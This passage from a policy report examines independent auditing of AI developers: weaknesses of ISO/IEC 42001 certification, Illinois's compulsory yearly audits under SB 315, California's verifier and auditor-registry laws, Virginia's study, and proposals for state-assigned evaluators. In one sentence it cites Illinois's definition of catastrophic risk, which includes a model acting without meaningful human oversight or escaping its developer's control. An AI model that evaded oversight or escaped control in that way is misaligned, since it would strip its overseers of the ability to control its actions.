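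The rules also address some of the conflicts of interest that damaged other audits. An AI certifier can't sell its clients advice on the system it certifies, which limits the kind of side business Enron's auditor had. It also can't market its work jointly with a consultancy's, or suggest that using a particular consultant would make certification easier. If the allegations against Delve are true, a certifier that worked with such a company in the same way would break these rules.

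A good management system would also make later checks easier. An auditor is much more likely to establish where training data came from if the developer keeps proper records and someone is responsible for them.

### The case against

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland while holding a certificate for its quality system. A developer could mislead an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor in the same way if the auditor checks procedures only against the developer's own records.

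Auditors normally agree the dates of their visits with the company. They can come at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to changes or follow up a suspension, but the rules don't require routine surprise visits. The company also chooses its certifier and can object to individual auditors on valid grounds. The certifier must show that commercial pressure doesn't affect its decisions, but the rules don't remove that pressure, whereas random assignment and central payment did in Gujarat.

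A certificate can also remain valid while the company's models change completely. Clients must promptly report anything that might affect the management system. The rules' examples include new owners, new managers and major changes to procedures, but not new models. If Automation Anywhere replaced every model it uses in 2027 but kept the same procedures, its certificate could remain valid until October 2028.

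Some consultants advertise very fast certification. E Com Security Solutions says that all its ISO/IEC 42001 clients have passed at the first attempt, and that its service typically takes two weeks, from the first assessment through setting up the management system to support during both stages of the audit. If a company had written its procedures only two weeks before an audit, the auditor would have almost no records to show whether staff followed them, though an advertisement isn't evidence of how certifiers behave.

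Certifiers limit what they promise. EY CertifyPoint certified Google under the same general rules, though for quality management rather than AI, and the certificate states that it expresses no "assurance on the performance of the organization" (EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate*).

### Certifying people, processes or firms

In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of outside checks: certifying the professionals who do them, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government favoured starting with the professionals, and planned to bring together experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

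That order makes sense partly because a certified process needs an agreed method, and researchers still disagree about how to test many of the claims developers make. An accreditation body needs a standard for judging firms, and ISO/IEC 42006 provides one for auditing management systems but not for measuring bias or tracing training data. Professional certification can begin with more general skills, such as judging evidence and recognising conflicts of interest. But even a competent, honest auditor can't verify a claim if the developer withholds the evidence.

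Individual auditors can already get certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT offers one for lead auditors and another for people who set up the management systems, at a standard price of €699 each, with online exams supervised remotely. ANAB has accredited both under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. The accreditation means that TRECCERT runs a sound assessment, but those who pass would still need the years of experience and the supervised audits that ISO/IEC 42006 requires to work for an accredited certifier.

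## Licensing AI auditors: Illinois, California and Virginia

Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 certification are voluntary. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California is setting up official lists of AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. Virginia has ordered a study that could lead to licensing.

### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

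Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, but Illinois legislators of both parties backed the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

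The audit requirement applies to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. At about six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 1 trillion parameters would exceed the computing threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A start-up with an equally powerful model but revenue of $400 million wouldn't need an audit.

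From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which a model gives expert help with certain weapons, acts without meaningful human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, including whether it followed its own framework, so the audit mostly covers claims about the developer's practices.

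An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it had hired such specialists. No state body has to approve the auditor. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither can have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the free credits developers give METR would count.

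The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, a right METR did not have at OpenAI. But the developer can make auditors work on its premises, limit the notes and copies they make, and require confidentiality. If the developer refuses to hand over a document, the auditor's main recourse is its report, which must describe the method and the kinds of information it reviewed.

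### "Substantially complied"

The auditor has to report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, the phrase "in substantial compliance" is inadequate because it can mislead.

Suppose a developer's framework requires the safety team to approve every release. In one year the developer makes 20 releases and skips the approval once, so it has followed the rule 95 per cent of the time. If the exception was a small update to a translation feature, most auditors would probably accept this as substantial compliance. If it was the company's most capable new model, where approval mattered most, one auditor might still report substantial compliance with one material deviation, while another might refuse. Readers could judge for themselves from the list of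 deviations, unless the developer redacts it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can make the same redactions if they ask to see the report. Unless the state obtains the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit, only the developer and the auditor can tell whether a redaction was justified.

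The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it skips the audit, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Members of the public can't sue under the act. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation, so a developer wouldn't necessarily save money by obeying. An auditor who signs a careless report doesn't face these penalties.

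### California: designated verifiers and a registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

The first, SB 813, concerns *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply and what criteria they must meet. The agency must consider at least their ability to assess risks, their technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and their independence from the company they assess. Applicants must also explain which tests and methods they plan to use.

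An IVO can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
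- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last item could matter to an organisation such as METR, which disclosed two security incidents in August 2026.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include audit findings. According to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law omits both the commission and the standards.

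The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its audit procedure, including the standards it uses, but doesn't have to pass an exam. It must assign people with the necessary skills to each audit, but the agency doesn't have to test those skills. Registering is therefore more like registering a business than getting a medical licence, although the agency can add professional standards later and remove auditors who break the rules.

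AB 1405 is strongest on what the audit report must contain. The auditor has to give the scope and results, document the basis for them, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. The report must also identify anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer denied an auditor access to older training runs that the audit was supposed to cover, the auditor would have to report that. But the auditor has to give the report only to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The auditor also signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, which covers the auditor's conduct but not the developer's.

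Auditors can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and can't audit systems they helped to build. A person who held a relevant job at the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the law also banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans this only during the audit. An auditor could therefore join the developer the week after an audit ends, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent.

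Licensed accountants have to register too, but they satisfy AB 1405's rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. This avoids giving accountants two similar sets of rules. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The board has experience with accountants, but it might struggle to judge whether one of them tested an AI model properly.

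### Virginia's study and the order of the dates

Under the original version of Virginia's HB 797, IVOs would have applied to the state's information technology agency for licences, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature replaced licensing with a study before passing the bill. The law, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to examine how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and how much a verification scheme would cost. The commission has to consider licences only if it recommends such a scheme.

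| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Virginia's commission reports to legislators. |
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois act takes effect, and large frontier developers must register basic details with the state. |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois developers must have frameworks and start hiring auditors. California's criteria for IVOs are due. |
| 1 January 2029 | California's registry is due, and unregistered auditors can no longer do covered audits there. |

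Developers in Illinois must therefore start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, and a year before its registry has to exist. SB 813 doesn't set a date for designating the first IVO, so there may be none to choose from. Amendments partly caused this gap. Under an earlier version of AB 1405, auditors would have started enrolling on 1 January 2027, a year before the Illinois audits.

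An earlier California registry would have helped only a little, because the registry is for auditors who work under California laws and Illinois doesn't require its auditors to join it. But an earlier one would have let developers and the public compare auditors' procedures before the first Illinois reports came out. AB 1405 also provides that it doesn't delay audits under other laws that take effect first.

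Illinois auditors will also have few past records to examine at first, because the framework and the audit become compulsory on the same day. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a similar framework, so most should have some records from before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the real one.

### What would the auditor measure against?

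Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, this phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but nothing comparable exists for the safety of frontier models. California's AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to use widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, the only generally recognised framework of its kind. ISO/IEC 42001 is another candidate, but it lets companies choose their own controls. An auditor could take rules about evidence from ISAE 3000, but would still need criteria for judging the developer.

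In practice, auditors in Illinois will probably judge a developer mainly against its own framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but doesn't set those thresholds. One developer could promise to hold back any model that gives meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, while another could promise to hold back only a model that can guide a novice through every step. Both could keep their promises and receive equally favourable audits, even if the second released a much more dangerous model.

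The act also doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. An AAL-1 auditor takes many of the developer's written assurances at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor samples the developer's records, but both could report substantial compliance. A reader would have to check the description of the method to tell which kind of audit it was.

### Claims about training data and bias

The author of a pirated novel, or an applicant whom hiring software rejected, will get little help from these laws.

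| Law | Training-data claims | Bias claims |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if they form part of how the developer manages catastrophic risk | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possibly, if the developer needs certain controls to comply with a state law on training data | Possibly, if it needs certain controls to comply with a state law on discrimination |
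| Virginia HB 797 | Not directly, because the study concerns personal injury and property damage | Not directly, for the same reason |

An Illinois audit could cover a training-data claim if, for instance, a developer promised in its framework to remove instructions for making pathogens from its training data. The auditor would have difficulty verifying that the developer had removed all of them, as is usually the case with claims of completeness.

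In California, an auditor could examine how a developer compiles the training-data summary that AB 2013 requires. But a developer with a sensible process could still leave a dataset out. The audit would also be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to hide its use of pirated books could choose not to order one.

### The argument for a market in verifiers

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, proposes that the government set standards for the outcomes it wants, such as a level of safety, and that licensed private firms compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers would opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". Fathom argues that even a well-intentioned developer can't be trusted to grade its own work.

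Licensing is attractive because private specialists might update their tests faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, about a February 2026 workshop, describes the aim as governance that keeps pace with the technology and scales beyond what governments can do alone.

The weak point of Fathom's design is that verifiers can compete for developers' business on leniency as well as skill, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did. The design could limit this if the government set precise outcomes and removed lenient verifiers. SB 813 provides for removal, but it leaves the agency to find suitable standards and doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests.

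The Transparency Coalition, which supported the California bills, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, whose reputations depend on the accounts they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But that threat didn't stop Andersen from giving Enron clean opinions, and TÜV Rheinland was still in business more than a decade after the breast-implant fraud was exposed. The risk to their reputations probably deters auditors less when a failure would take years to discover.

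### Objections from industry and from advocates

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. The Chamber's witness argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, so a registry would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust.

This concern is reasonable, because Illinois's phrase "substantially complied" could cover both releases. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because standards often follow practice. Schellman and other firms had certified several large companies' AI management systems before ISO and IEC published their rules for AI certifiers. A state could start with narrow questions that leave less room for opinion, such as whether the safety team approved each release on the date the developer gave.

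The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. The danger is greatest if an audit shields the developer from lawsuits. SB 813 doesn't go that far. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can consider it but doesn't have to rule for the developer.

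The wording refers to an audit having been done, not to its findings. A developer could present the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the harm. The injured person could argue this more easily with the auditor's list of limitations. Developers would get much less than a guarantee of legal protection, so Fathom's "legal clarity" may not persuade many of them to volunteer for one.

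Another worry is that AI companies will shape the rules. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but they have an interest in tests that their employers' models will pass.

### Who would check the auditors?

The "auditor of auditors" that AVERI's Brundage and colleagues propose could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under AB 1405, California's agency would have some of the same powers but would depend on complaints about registered auditors to prompt its investigations. The law doesn't require the agency to inspect a selection of audits every year, which the PCAOB does for audits of company accounts. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that complaints alone are a poor way to find problems. An auditor's staff would be best placed to complain about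 a frontier audit, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

No one oversees AI auditors in Illinois. The state's attorney general could still discover a bad audit by investigating the developer, for example after an accident.

### Evaluators chosen by the state

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger rules for frontier developers, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term accuses leading companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

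California legislators introduced a similar bill, AB 1, on 7 December. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, according to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Bauer-Kahan also wrote AB 1405. AB 1 would define "large" as spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so it could cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. It would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

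If the state assigned the evaluators, developers couldn't shop around for lenient ones. That would remove one of the incentives that corrupted Gujarat's audits, but it wouldn't address Lilian Edwards's concern that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will come to share their outlook.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the state order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. A verifier could compare those figures with records of what each machine was doing. However, "reducing risks" would need a careful definition, because a developer might otherwise count ordinary work on making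 its chatbot more reliable as risk reduction.

Mowshowitz expects critics to call these bills regulatory capture too, but argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. Audit costs alone are also unlikely to keep many rivals out. A $1 million audit would be 1 per cent of the research budget of the smallest company that AB 1 would class as large. Limits on training or computing power could affect competition much more.

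Congress could overrule the states before any of this happens. According to Newsweek, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. If Congress passed it in 2027 and courts applied it to the Illinois act, developers might not have to hire their first auditors until 2030.
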